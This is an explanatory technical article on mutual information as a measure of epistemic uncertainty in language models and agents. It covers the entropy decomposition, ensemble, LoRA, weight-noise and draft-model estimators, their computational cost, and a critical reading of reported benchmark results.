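# Mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in language-model agents, and what it costs to estimate

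## Mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain even with full knowledge, because the outcome is random or the question has several valid answers. Machine-learning researchers commonly measure epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. For a large language model, the two things are the model's answer and its parameters, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds to a text. Mutual information is simple to define but hard to estimate for a language model, and it gets harder when the model runs as an agent that takes many actions in a row.

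Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili will give each answer a probability of one half, exactly as for the coin, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word. The same contrast applies to language models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as its example of irreducible uncertainty, because no extra context or training text would let a model do better than 50%. When a model is uncertain because it never learned a fact, or learned it badly, adding the fact to the prompt or the training data removes the uncertainty.

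The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter when a system must answer at once, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. It matters when the system can refuse, wait or gather more information. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match each kind of uncertainty to a response. The system should ask the user a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and search or hand the task to someone else when a fact is missing. A 50/50 prediction alone doesn't indicate which response is appropriate.

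### The decomposition

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over possible answers $y$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.469 bits, and an answer that is certain has 0. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give results in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

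The coin and the Swahili word both have an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. The standard approach is to also consider uncertainty about the model itself. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the parameters, $\theta$, whereas Bayesian statistics uses a posterior, a distribution over all the settings that remain plausible after training. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the spread of this posterior represents epistemic uncertainty, because if very different settings explain the training data about equally well, there was too little data to decide between them.

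Take a question $x$ and write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. Averaging over the posterior gives the combined prediction $\bar p(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(y)]$. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

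The middle term is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ that would remain if we knew the right parameters $\Theta$. Fixing $\theta$ removes all doubt about the model, so any spread left in $p_\theta$ counts as aleatoric. Because the right $\theta$ is unknown, the formula averages the entropy of $p_\theta$ over the possible values of $\theta$. The last term, the mutual information, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus this average entropy. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) is an early and much-cited source for using this split with neural networks.

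Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the expected drop in the entropy of the parameters when the true answer to $x$ is revealed, as Depeweg and colleagues show. The model would therefore learn a lot from the answer to a question with high mutual information. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed using mutual information to choose which example to pay a human to label next, and called this method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The later use, discussed here, treats high mutual information as a warning about the model's answer.

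"Disagreement" can be made exact with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If someone designs the shortest possible code for answers that follow $q$ and then uses it on answers that follow $p$, the KL divergence is the average number of bits per answer that the mismatch adds. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

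Now measure how far each plausible model lies from the average model, and average the result over the posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big] - \sum_y \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(y)]\log_2 \bar p(y) = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big].$$

The last step holds because $\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(y)] = \bar p(y)$. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the plausible models from their own average, so it can never be negative. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) start from this identity to build their estimator in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*.

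In practice, an ensemble of $M$ models, called members, replaces the posterior, and every average over $\theta$ becomes an average over the members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write out this version in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where the epistemic term becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members' predictions.

### Two models and two answers

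Suppose only two models, A and B, remain plausible, each with probability one half, and a question has two possible answers. The table gives the probability each model assigns to each answer, and the resulting quantities in bits.

| Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
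| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in each of the top three rows, so the total entropy is 1 bit in all three and does not distinguish them. When both models assign 50/50, learning which model is right would not help anyone predict the answer. When the models are certain of opposite answers, all of the uncertainty is about which model is right, and learning that would settle the question. Mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit here, because identifying one of two equally plausible models takes only 1 bit of information.

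The 90/10 against 10/90 row has both kinds of uncertainty. Either model alone leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and the other $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits come from not knowing which model to trust. The KL form gives the same figure, because each model lies $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5) = 0.531$ bits from the 50/50 average. In the bottom row, both models make the same mildly uncertain prediction, so the mutual information falls back to zero. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a paper on choosing which galaxy images people should classify by hand, attributes high mutual information to "confident disagreement between possible models".

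On small problems, mutual information can behave largely as intended. Depeweg and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each, small enough for a good approximation to the posterior. In one test, they drew 750 inputs that left some regions sparsely covered, and they varied the output noise across the inputs. The estimated mutual information rose in the sparse regions, while total entropy failed to pick them out. In a simulated control problem, however, mutual information peaked where the system was hard to learn rather than where data were scarcest. They then used mutual information and total entropy separately to choose which new points to label. After 150 rounds, mutual information had produced the better model on two of three problems and about the same model on the third.

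That is decent evidence for the idea, though at a scale many orders of magnitude smaller than a language model's. Wimmer and colleagues question whether the decomposition's terms are the right measures even in principle, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they can be poor estimators of what people think they measure.

### A single checkpoint gives zero

A deployed language model is a single checkpoint, one saved setting of the parameters $\theta$. If the posterior puts all its probability on that setting, the average prediction is that model's own prediction, so the two entropies in the decomposition are equal and the mutual information is zero for every question.

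The formula correctly gives zero when the learner is certain of one distribution. Wimmer and colleagues list this among the basic requirements for any measure of epistemic uncertainty. The error is in the input, which assumes such certainty even though training leaves some doubt about the values of billions of parameters. As Lin and colleagues point out, the decomposition then counts all the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, even where it reflects missing knowledge. A checkpoint that gives each meaning of "kichwa" a probability of one half would get 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the same as for the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the corresponding point about any neural network with ordinary training, which produces probabilities but no information about how far to trust them.

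Sampling more answers from one checkpoint does not solve this problem, because every answer comes from the same distribution $p_\theta$. A thousand answers to the same question give a good estimate of that distribution's entropy, but they give no information about what other plausible models would have answered.

Every estimator therefore has to introduce variation from outside. The most literal way is to train several models separately, which takes several times as much compute. Park and colleagues use less compute in their experiments by adding random noise to the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and treating the perturbed copies as if they were samples from a posterior. Other methods keep the parameters fixed and vary the model's input text.

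This choice determines what the resulting number measures, as well as how much computation it takes. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) keeps one model and adds different clarifications to the question. The mathematics is the same, but disagreement between the answers to the clarified versions now points to ambiguity in the question, which is aleatoric. Even with a true posterior, the number depends on assumptions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* warns that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior (the distribution over parameters before training) and the assumed form of the model are well chosen. A figure such as "half a bit of epistemic uncertainty" is therefore always relative to some set of alternatives, and two papers that report it may have used quite different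 sets.

Park and colleagues call the direct calculation prohibitive for language models, since approximating the average means running many copies of a model that takes a lot of compute. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) goes further and claims that mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. That is hard to dispute for the exact quantity, but it seems too strong for approximations, since Park and colleagues offer one and test it. However, they can only compare their approximation with the noisy copies they made themselves.

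### What text adds to the difficulty

The sums in the formulas run over every possible answer. They are easy to compute for an image classifier with a thousand categories. A language model, however, writes its output as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. That is too many to enumerate, so estimators use generations, which are complete outputs sampled from the model.

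Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that improbable sentences dominate the average that defines entropy, because their log-probabilities are large and negative, and that a small sample will mostly miss them. Sentence length also affects entropy. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer sentence tends to have a lower probability and contribute more to the entropy, even when the model is no less sure of its content.

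Entropy also depends on whether different wordings of the same answer are counted separately. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over exact wordings is 1.36 bits (they report 0.94 nats). The first two answers belong to one meaning cluster, which is a group of generations with the same meaning. Combining their probabilities gives that cluster 90% and reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits.

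Kuhn and colleagues put two generations in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" does not imply "The capital of France is Paris" on its own, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" A much smaller language model, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, checks the pair in both directions. The researchers labelled 300 generations by hand and found that the model's classifications were correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Entropy over these clusters, called semantic entropy, has since become an uncertainty score used on its own.

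Meaning clusters matter just as much for mutual information, because without them two versions of a model can appear to disagree when their answers mean the same thing. Suppose one version always answers "Paris" and the other always answers "It's Paris". The mutual information is zero over meanings, but over exact wordings it is one bit, the most that two models can produce, as in the second row of the table above. An estimator that works on raw text may therefore measure differences in style between the versions.

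Finally, the model's probabilities may be unavailable. With full access to a model, one can run it over a given text and read off the probability it assigns to that text, which is called a scoring pass. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, observed that many commercial models, available only through the provider's interface, give no access to parameters or output probabilities. One workaround they describe is to substitute the probabilities from a weaker open model. Another is to sample many generations and estimate the probabilities from counts, which costs more.

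### Agents, and the usual test

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a language model that works towards a goal by acting: it searches the web, calls other programs, edits files or sends messages, and reads what comes back before it acts again. One action together with the observation it brings in makes up a step. The full sequence from the starting state onwards is a trajectory, which Lin and colleagues write as

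$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

with $s_0$ for the starting state, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for the observation that follows.

The decomposition above assumes a question $x$ and an answer $Y$. For an agent, the choice of $Y$ is not obvious. It could be the next action, in which case each step gets its own value, or the entire trajectory, in which case a single sample may take many model calls. Part of the trajectory also comes from tools and other people rather than the model. Clustering by meaning is somewhat less reliable for actions too, because, as Lin and colleagues remark, whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task, which a check of sentence meaning will not capture.

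Nobody can observe a language model's true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by whether it predicts mistakes. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly picked right answer. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

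*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports results on real benchmarks, though its estimator uses the gradients of a single model and does not measure mutual information. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, a combination of its aleatoric and epistemic scores reached an AUROC of 0.63. On TriviaQA, its epistemic score alone fell to near chance, even though trivia questions mainly test knowledge and the score is supposed to detect when knowledge is missing.

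AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can do well even if its values in bits are badly off. Any signal that correlates with errors can also do well, whatever the cause of the correlation. Lin and colleagues single out length as one such cause. If long answers are more often wrong and also receive higher scores, the score will look informative for that reason alone. Agent trajectories vary greatly in length. A high AUROC is therefore stronger evidence that a score helps catch mistakes than that it measures missing knowledge.

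Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four ways. Some keep to the definition and build several versions of the model, by training or perturbation, on the grounds that the versions will disagree where knowledge is missing. Others question the deployed model repeatedly under changed prompts, expecting its answers to vary more where it lacks knowledge. A more pragmatic group does not estimate mutual information and instead looks for signals that need less compute, such as semantic entropy, and still catch errors well enough. A fourth group, concerned with agents, argues that uncertainty about a single answer is the wrong target, because users need to know how uncertainty grows or is resolved over the whole trajectory.

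## The case for comparing several versions of the model

If epistemic uncertainty is doubt about a model's parameters, measuring it means varying the parameters. Researchers who take this view therefore look for ways to get other plausible checkpoints without using too much compute. Before large language models, researchers usually built an ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting weights. Each run ended with different parameters that fit the training data about equally well.

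In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) worked out what this requires when a model outputs a sequence instead of a single label. They trained ten models to translate English into German, ten to translate English into French, and six to recognise speech. They call epistemic uncertainty "knowledge uncertainty" and aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty".

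Malinin and Gales's best evidence for mutual information came from giving French sentences to the English-to-German models. The ensemble often copied the French into its output with high confidence, so total entropy was low on inputs it should have flagged. Malinin and Gales used AUROC to measure how well each score separated unfamiliar sentences from ordinary English ones. For the French sentences, total entropy reached 0.27 at best, which means the French usually scored lower than the ordinary English, while mutual information reached 0.65. For English sentences with their words shuffled, total entropy reached about 0.85 at best and mutual information about 0.97.

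The result reversed when they looked for poor translations of ordinary sentences. For German, total entropy scored 46% and mutual information 27%, on a scale where 0% is an uninformative ranking and 100% is a perfect one. So mutual information was better at recognising inputs unlike the training data than at catching mistakes, which is the test most later work on language models uses.

### One token or the whole answer

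The members of an ensemble can disagree about the next token or about the whole answer. For the next token, the calculation is exact and easy: each member gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the decomposition applies directly. The chain rule of information theory links this to the whole answer:

$$I(Y;\Theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[I(Y_t;\Theta\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

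Here $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. Each term measures how much the next token would reveal about which member is right, given those earlier tokens. The earlier tokens are also evidence about which member is right, so the calculation must give more weight to the members that assigned them higher probability.

Suppose a question has a two-digit answer. Member A is certain it is 17, member B is certain it is 42, and each writes its own second digit whatever the first digit was. With the members weighted equally, the mutual information of the whole answer is 1 bit, because the answer reveals which of the two members wrote it. The first digit alone already reveals this. If the calculation still weights the members equally at the second digit, it counts the disagreement between 7 and 2 as another bit, for a total of 2 bits instead of 1.

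Malinin and Gales use this simplification in their main comparisons, and they acknowledge that it does not converge to the whole-sequence value however many samples one takes. Its appeal was that it required little extra computation. Ensembles translate better than single models, so a translation service might already run ten models together, and the token-level disagreement can be calculated from their existing outputs. For a language model that runs as a single checkpoint, measuring this disagreement requires additional computation.

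They also proposed a substitute, reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence and measures how far the average prediction lies from each member's prediction. One can estimate it properly from sequences that the ensemble generates jointly, without sampling from each member separately. It raised the AUROC on French input to about 0.80. However, it is a different quantity from mutual information and is not part of the decomposition of total entropy.

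When Malinin and Gales combined the members over whole sequences, as the definition requires, the AUROC of mutual information for detecting French input fell from 0.65 to 0.23. They could not explain why combining the members token by token works better.

### The full calculation and its cost

Estimating the whole-answer quantity properly takes $K$ members and $N$ generations from each:

1. Generate $N$ answers from every member. Call the $n$-th answer from member $k$ $y_{k,n}$.
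2. Score every answer under every member, including the members that did not write it.
3. Average the members' probabilities for each answer to get $\bar p(y_{k,n})$.
4. Subtract the logarithm of that average from the logarithm of the writer's own probability, and average the differences over all the answers.

In symbols,

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log_2 p_k(y_{k,n})-\log_2 \bar p(y_{k,n})\Big].$$

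For example, suppose member A writes an answer and assigns it a probability of 0.02, while member B assigns it 0.005. The average probability is 0.0125, so the answer contributes $\log_2(0.02/0.0125)=0.68$ bits. If B then writes an answer and assigns it 0.01, while A assigns it 0.03, the average is 0.02 and the contribution is $-1$ bit. The estimate is the mean of the two contributions, $-0.16$ bits. True mutual information is never negative, so this result shows how unreliable a small sample can be.

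With $K=5$ and $N=10$, the procedure takes 50 generations and 250 sequence scores. Fifty of the scores come with generation, because a model computes the probability of each token as it samples it. The other 200 need separate scoring passes. A scoring pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating the same text but much less time, since the model can process all the tokens at once. The full estimate therefore takes about 250 times as much arithmetic as a single answer.

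The number of generations grows in proportion to $K$, but the number of extra scoring passes is $K(K-1)N$, which grows roughly as the square of $K$. Ten members with ten generations each would need 100 generations and 900 extra passes, in addition to the compute for training the members and the memory for holding them.

### Why the estimate cannot exceed log K

The average probability $\bar p(y)$ gives each member's probability a weight of $1/K$, so it is at least $p_k(y)/K$. The ratio $p_k(y)/\bar p(y)$ is therefore at most $K$, and its logarithm is at most $\log K$. The average of these logarithms is also at most $\log K$, for any $N$. This limit is 1 bit for two members, 1.58 bits for three, 2.32 bits for five and 3.32 bits for ten.

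This limit matters most when epistemic uncertainty is high. If a posterior contains a thousand equally plausible versions of a model, each assigning all its probability to a different answer, the true mutual information is $\log_2 1000$, or almost 10 bits. A five-member ensemble can give an estimate of at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. It could give the same estimate if the posterior contained only five different answers.

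Long answers can reach the ceiling even when the members differ only slightly, for example in wording. Suppose the member that generated a text gives each token, on average, a log-probability 0.05 bits higher than the other four members do. After 200 tokens the gap is 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000. The average probability across the five members is then almost exactly one fifth of the generating member's probability, and the text contributes 2.32 bits.

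Malinin and Gales divide the estimate by the number of tokens so that they can compare sentences of different lengths. This does not help once the estimate has reached its ceiling, because the result for an answer of $T$ tokens is then close to $2.32/T$, which depends only on length. Summing token-level values avoids the ceiling, but only because the sum counts the same disagreement repeatedly, as in the two-digit example.

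### LoRA ensembles

Training five large language models from scratch is out of the question for almost everyone, so researchers looked for members that share most of their weights. One option is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a model, which means to continue its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

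$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ and $k$, the dimensions of $W_0$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, but with $r=8$ the two thin matrices have only 65,536 between them.

One builds an ensemble by training several such corrections on the same frozen model, each from different random starting values. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, did this with five members on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each member added 3,407,872 trainable parameters, about 0.05% of the model's size. Training so few parameters saves memory and time, but it saves little computation when the model answers, because each member still has to run the whole model with its own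 correction.

Balabanov and Linander avoided generation by using multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single token, so they reduced the output to five letters and a sixth category for everything else. They could then compute the ensemble's mutual information exactly in five passes, without sampling answers.

Balabanov and Linander's results show how much mutual information depends on training. They fine-tuned one ensemble on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and its loss on held-out questions was lowest after three passes through the data. With further training, the members grew more confident in different answers, which raised the mutual information even on the kind of question they had trained on. Another ensemble, fine-tuned on science and mathematics questions, had higher mutual information on held-out questions of that kind than on questions from the other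 two datasets, which it had not trained on. Balabanov and Linander suggest that science questions are harder for the model to learn. The small training set, which they give as the reason for fast overfitting, could also have contributed.

The ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA had a different problem with science questions, where many of its wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information because the members made similarly broad predictions. Balabanov and Linander interpret the broad predictions as a lack of knowledge, but the decomposition classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric. Their definition of aleatoric uncertainty allows for this because it includes cases in which the architecture is the limiting factor, such as a model asked for the square root of 123456789, although that question has a single correct answer.

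Such shared ignorance is likely because all five members have the same frozen weights, so whatever the original model failed to learn is missing from all of them. A LoRA ensemble mainly represents uncertainty about what the fine-tuning data taught, and very little about the original 7 billion parameters. Separately trained models share less, but they usually have the same architecture and training data, and their disagreement may also shrink as models grow.

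### Random noise in the weights

It is also possible to skip training entirely. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, make copies of a finished model by adding random noise to some of its matrices:

$$W = W_0 + U'\varepsilon^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U'$ are the eight directions in which $W_0$ acts most strongly, and the entries of $\varepsilon$ are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise is added to the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The original model writes one answer, and the noisy copies assign probabilities to every possible next token at each position in it. The answer's score is the sum of the token-level mutual information. The copies only score the existing answer, so with the default of two copies the method needs a minimum of one generation and two scoring passes, compared with 50 generations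 and 200 extra passes in the calculation above.

The method takes little compute because it makes two large assumptions. The first is that the noise has the same standard deviation in every matrix and does not depend on the training data. A real posterior is narrow for weights that the data determine well and wide for the rest. More noise also makes the copies differ more, so the size of the estimate depends on the noise level that the researchers choose.

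The other assumption is that the model draws new parameters at every token. If so, earlier tokens give no evidence about the parameters used for the next one, and equal weights are correct. The two-digit example then does contain 2 bits, but they are information about two independent draws, not about which single version of the model is right. Zhang and colleagues adopt this assumption because they consider a single draw for the whole sequence incompatible with token-by-token generation. Their proof that the sum is an unbiased estimate of uncertainty about the question relies on this assumption and on sampling answers from the average prediction, but in their experiments the unperturbed model generates the answers. With two copies, each token can add at most 1 bit, so the sum for a 300-token answer could reach 300 bits.

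Zhang and colleagues tested how well the scores identify wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives their AUROC results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH500 and DeepScaleR. The last column shows the best rival method they tried. Self-Certainty and DeepConf both compute confidence from the token probabilities of a single model.

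| Dataset | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.833 (DeepConf) |
| MATH500 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.764 (Self-Certainty) |
| DeepScaleR | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.767 (Self-Certainty) |

The scores work well on the two harder sets, but these results give little reason to separate out the epistemic part. The epistemic part did slightly better than total uncertainty on MATH500 and worse on the other two sets.

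The length effect described earlier may explain some of the success. TokUR's total uncertainty sums the entropy of the model's token predictions, with a little noise added, so longer answers tend to score higher. One rival averages the entropy over the answer instead, without the noise, and reached only 0.580 on MATH500.

When Zhang and colleagues corrected for length, the epistemic score did slightly better. They sampled solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the lowest uncertainty and took a majority vote. With 256 solutions per MATH500 problem, the 8B model was right 65.3% of the time using epistemic uncertainty and 63.9% using total uncertainty. The standard deviations over ten repeats were 0.8 and 0.4 points, so the difference is probably real, but it is small for a method that samples 256 solutions.

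The epistemic score did worst on a test of factual knowledge, where it should have done best. The test, FactScore, splits a generated text into individual claims and checks each one. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 52.4% of the claims were correct. In the half of the answers with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, only 45.3% were correct, so selecting by this score was worse than not selecting. In the half with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, 61.5% were correct. This is only one small model, but the result makes it hard to accept that the noise reveals which facts the model is missing. Zhang and colleagues list the high variance of their estimates as an unsolved problem.

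### Small models trained to imitate the large one

Even two or three noisy passes through a large model may be too many if every answer needs them. Park and colleagues replace the noisy copies with small "draft" models. Some language-model services already use a draft model to speed up generation. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model, called the target, checks them in a single pass.

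Let $\bar p$ be the target's average prediction over its plausible versions, let $q_1,\dots,q_K$ be the predictions of the drafts, and let $\bar q$ be the drafts' average. The true mutual information is the average divergence of the target's versions from $\bar p$. Park and colleagues assume that the drafts can stand in for those versions, and so estimate it as the average divergence of the drafts from $\bar p$. Writing $q_k/\bar p$ as $(q_k/\bar q)(\bar q/\bar p)$ turns the logarithm into a sum:

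$$\frac1K\sum_k\sum_y q_k\log\frac{q_k}{\bar p}
=\frac1K\sum_k\sum_y q_k\log\frac{q_k}{\bar q}
+\sum_y\Big(\frac1K\sum_k q_k\Big)\log\frac{\bar q}{\bar p}.$$

The bracket on the right is just $\bar q$, so

$$\frac1K\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\,\|\,\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{JSD}(q_1,\dots,q_K)}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{distance from the target}},$$

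where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The disagreement among the drafts is at most $\log K$, but their distance from the target has no such limit.

Suppose one draft gives two possible answers probabilities of 90/10, another gives 50/50, and the target's average is 90/10. The drafts average 70/30. They disagree by 0.147 bits, and their average is 0.222 bits from the target's, for a total of 0.369 bits. If every plausible version of the target also predicts 90/10, its true mutual information is zero, and the whole 0.369 bits comes from the drafts being different models.

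This exposes a weakness in the assumption. If the drafts were a representative sample of the target's plausible versions, their average prediction would match the target's, and the distance between the two would be zero. A large distance is therefore evidence that the drafts are poor substitutes for those versions, but not necessarily that the target lacks knowledge.

Two training strategies are meant to make the drafts better substitutes. One, Online Stochastic Distillation, trains a single model to reproduce $\bar p$, so that nobody has to run many versions of the target to compute the average. In every training step, it draws new noisy copies of the target and pushes the student's prediction $q$ towards theirs by reducing the average divergence. That average obeys

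$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)\big]=I(Y;\Theta)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The student cannot change the mutual information, so the best it can do is predict $\bar p$, which brings the divergence between $\bar p$ and $q$ to zero.

The other strategy, Data-Diverse Drafts, aims to keep the drafts from becoming alike. The target generates several answers to each training question, and each draft trains on a separate part of the resulting text. Park and colleagues report that drafts that differ only in their starting weights converge towards the same prediction, and their disagreement almost disappears.

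They tested the method on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and 3-billion-parameter drafts. The "true" uncertainty came from a simulated posterior made of three copies of the 8B model with random noise in their weights. The error below is the root-mean-square difference between the estimates and this reference, and the rank correlation measures how well the estimates reproduce the reference's ordering. GKD and MiniLLM are existing methods for training a small model to imitate a large one.

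| Drafts | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3266 | 0.8781 |
| GKD | 0.3107 | 0.8981 |
| MiniLLM | 0.3029 | 0.8994 |
| Same data, noisy starting weights | 0.3166 | 0.9159 |
| Separate data, noisy starting weights | 0.3140 | 0.9175 |
| Separate data only (Data-Diverse Drafts) | 0.2036 | 0.9165 |

The headline result is a cut of about 37% in estimation error, from 0.3266 with untrained drafts to 0.2036. Compared with MiniLLM, the best existing method in the table, the cut is about 33%. Both comparisons use a reference that reflects noise the researchers chose rather than the uncertainty left by the model's actual training.

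It is also unclear whether the gain comes from using separate data. The drafts that had both separate data and noisy starting weights did hardly better than the untrained ones. In another comparison, three drafts trained on a single part of the data had an error of 0.2050, and nine drafts trained on three parts had an error of 0.2024. One trained draft, copied three times with a little noise, had an error of 0.2122. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training a draft on the target's answers without disturbing its starting weights, and a single draft is enough to get nearly all of it.

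The abstract describes the added computation at inference as negligible, but the paper's own count is less favourable. Its version of TokUR runs the 8B model three times, which is counted as 24 billion parameters. Six 3B drafts and one pass of the 8B model come to 26 billion, or 1.08 times TokUR's total. (Another table gives 0.75 times, which matches the six drafts without the 8B pass.) With six 1B drafts, the total is 14 billion, or 0.58 times. The drafts would add almost no computation only for a service that already runs all six, and someone would still have to train them first.

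Better estimates of the reference did not improve detection of wrong answers. Trained 3B drafts had an AUROC of 0.7839, untrained ones 0.7853 and TokUR 0.7823. Training did reduce the average gap between predicted and actual error rates, from 0.076 to 0.058. The trained 1B drafts had an estimation error of 0.4437, more than twice that of the 3B drafts, but still reached an AUROC of 0.7781.

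## The case for questioning one model in several ways

Adding noise to a model's weights or fine-tuning it several times requires access to its parameters, which most users of commercial models do not have. Other researchers keep one checkpoint and vary the prompt. They add an earlier answer or a clarification, or reword the question, and measure how much the model's answers change. The formulas are close to those for an ensemble, but the result measures the effect of whatever the researchers varied, which may be unrelated to the model's knowledge.

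### What a second answer reveals

The theoretical case rests on an inequality about two answers to the same question. Suppose the model with the right parameters $\Theta$, which are unknown, independently generates two answers, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. The first answer is evidence about $\Theta$, so it may provide information about the second to someone who does not know $\Theta$, but none to someone who does.

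The chain rule gives two ways to write the information that $Y_1$ provides about $\Theta$ and $Y_2$ together:

$$I(Y_1;\Theta,Y_2)=I(Y_1;\Theta)+\underbrace{I(Y_1;Y_2\mid\Theta)}_{=\,0}=I(Y_1;Y_2)+\underbrace{I(Y_1;\Theta\mid Y_2)}_{\ge\,0}.$$

The term marked zero vanishes because the answers are independent once $\Theta$ is fixed, and the last term cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(Y_1;Y_2)\le I(Y_1;\Theta).$$

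The right-hand side is the epistemic term of the decomposition. The left-hand side involves only answers, so in principle one can estimate it without varying any parameters.

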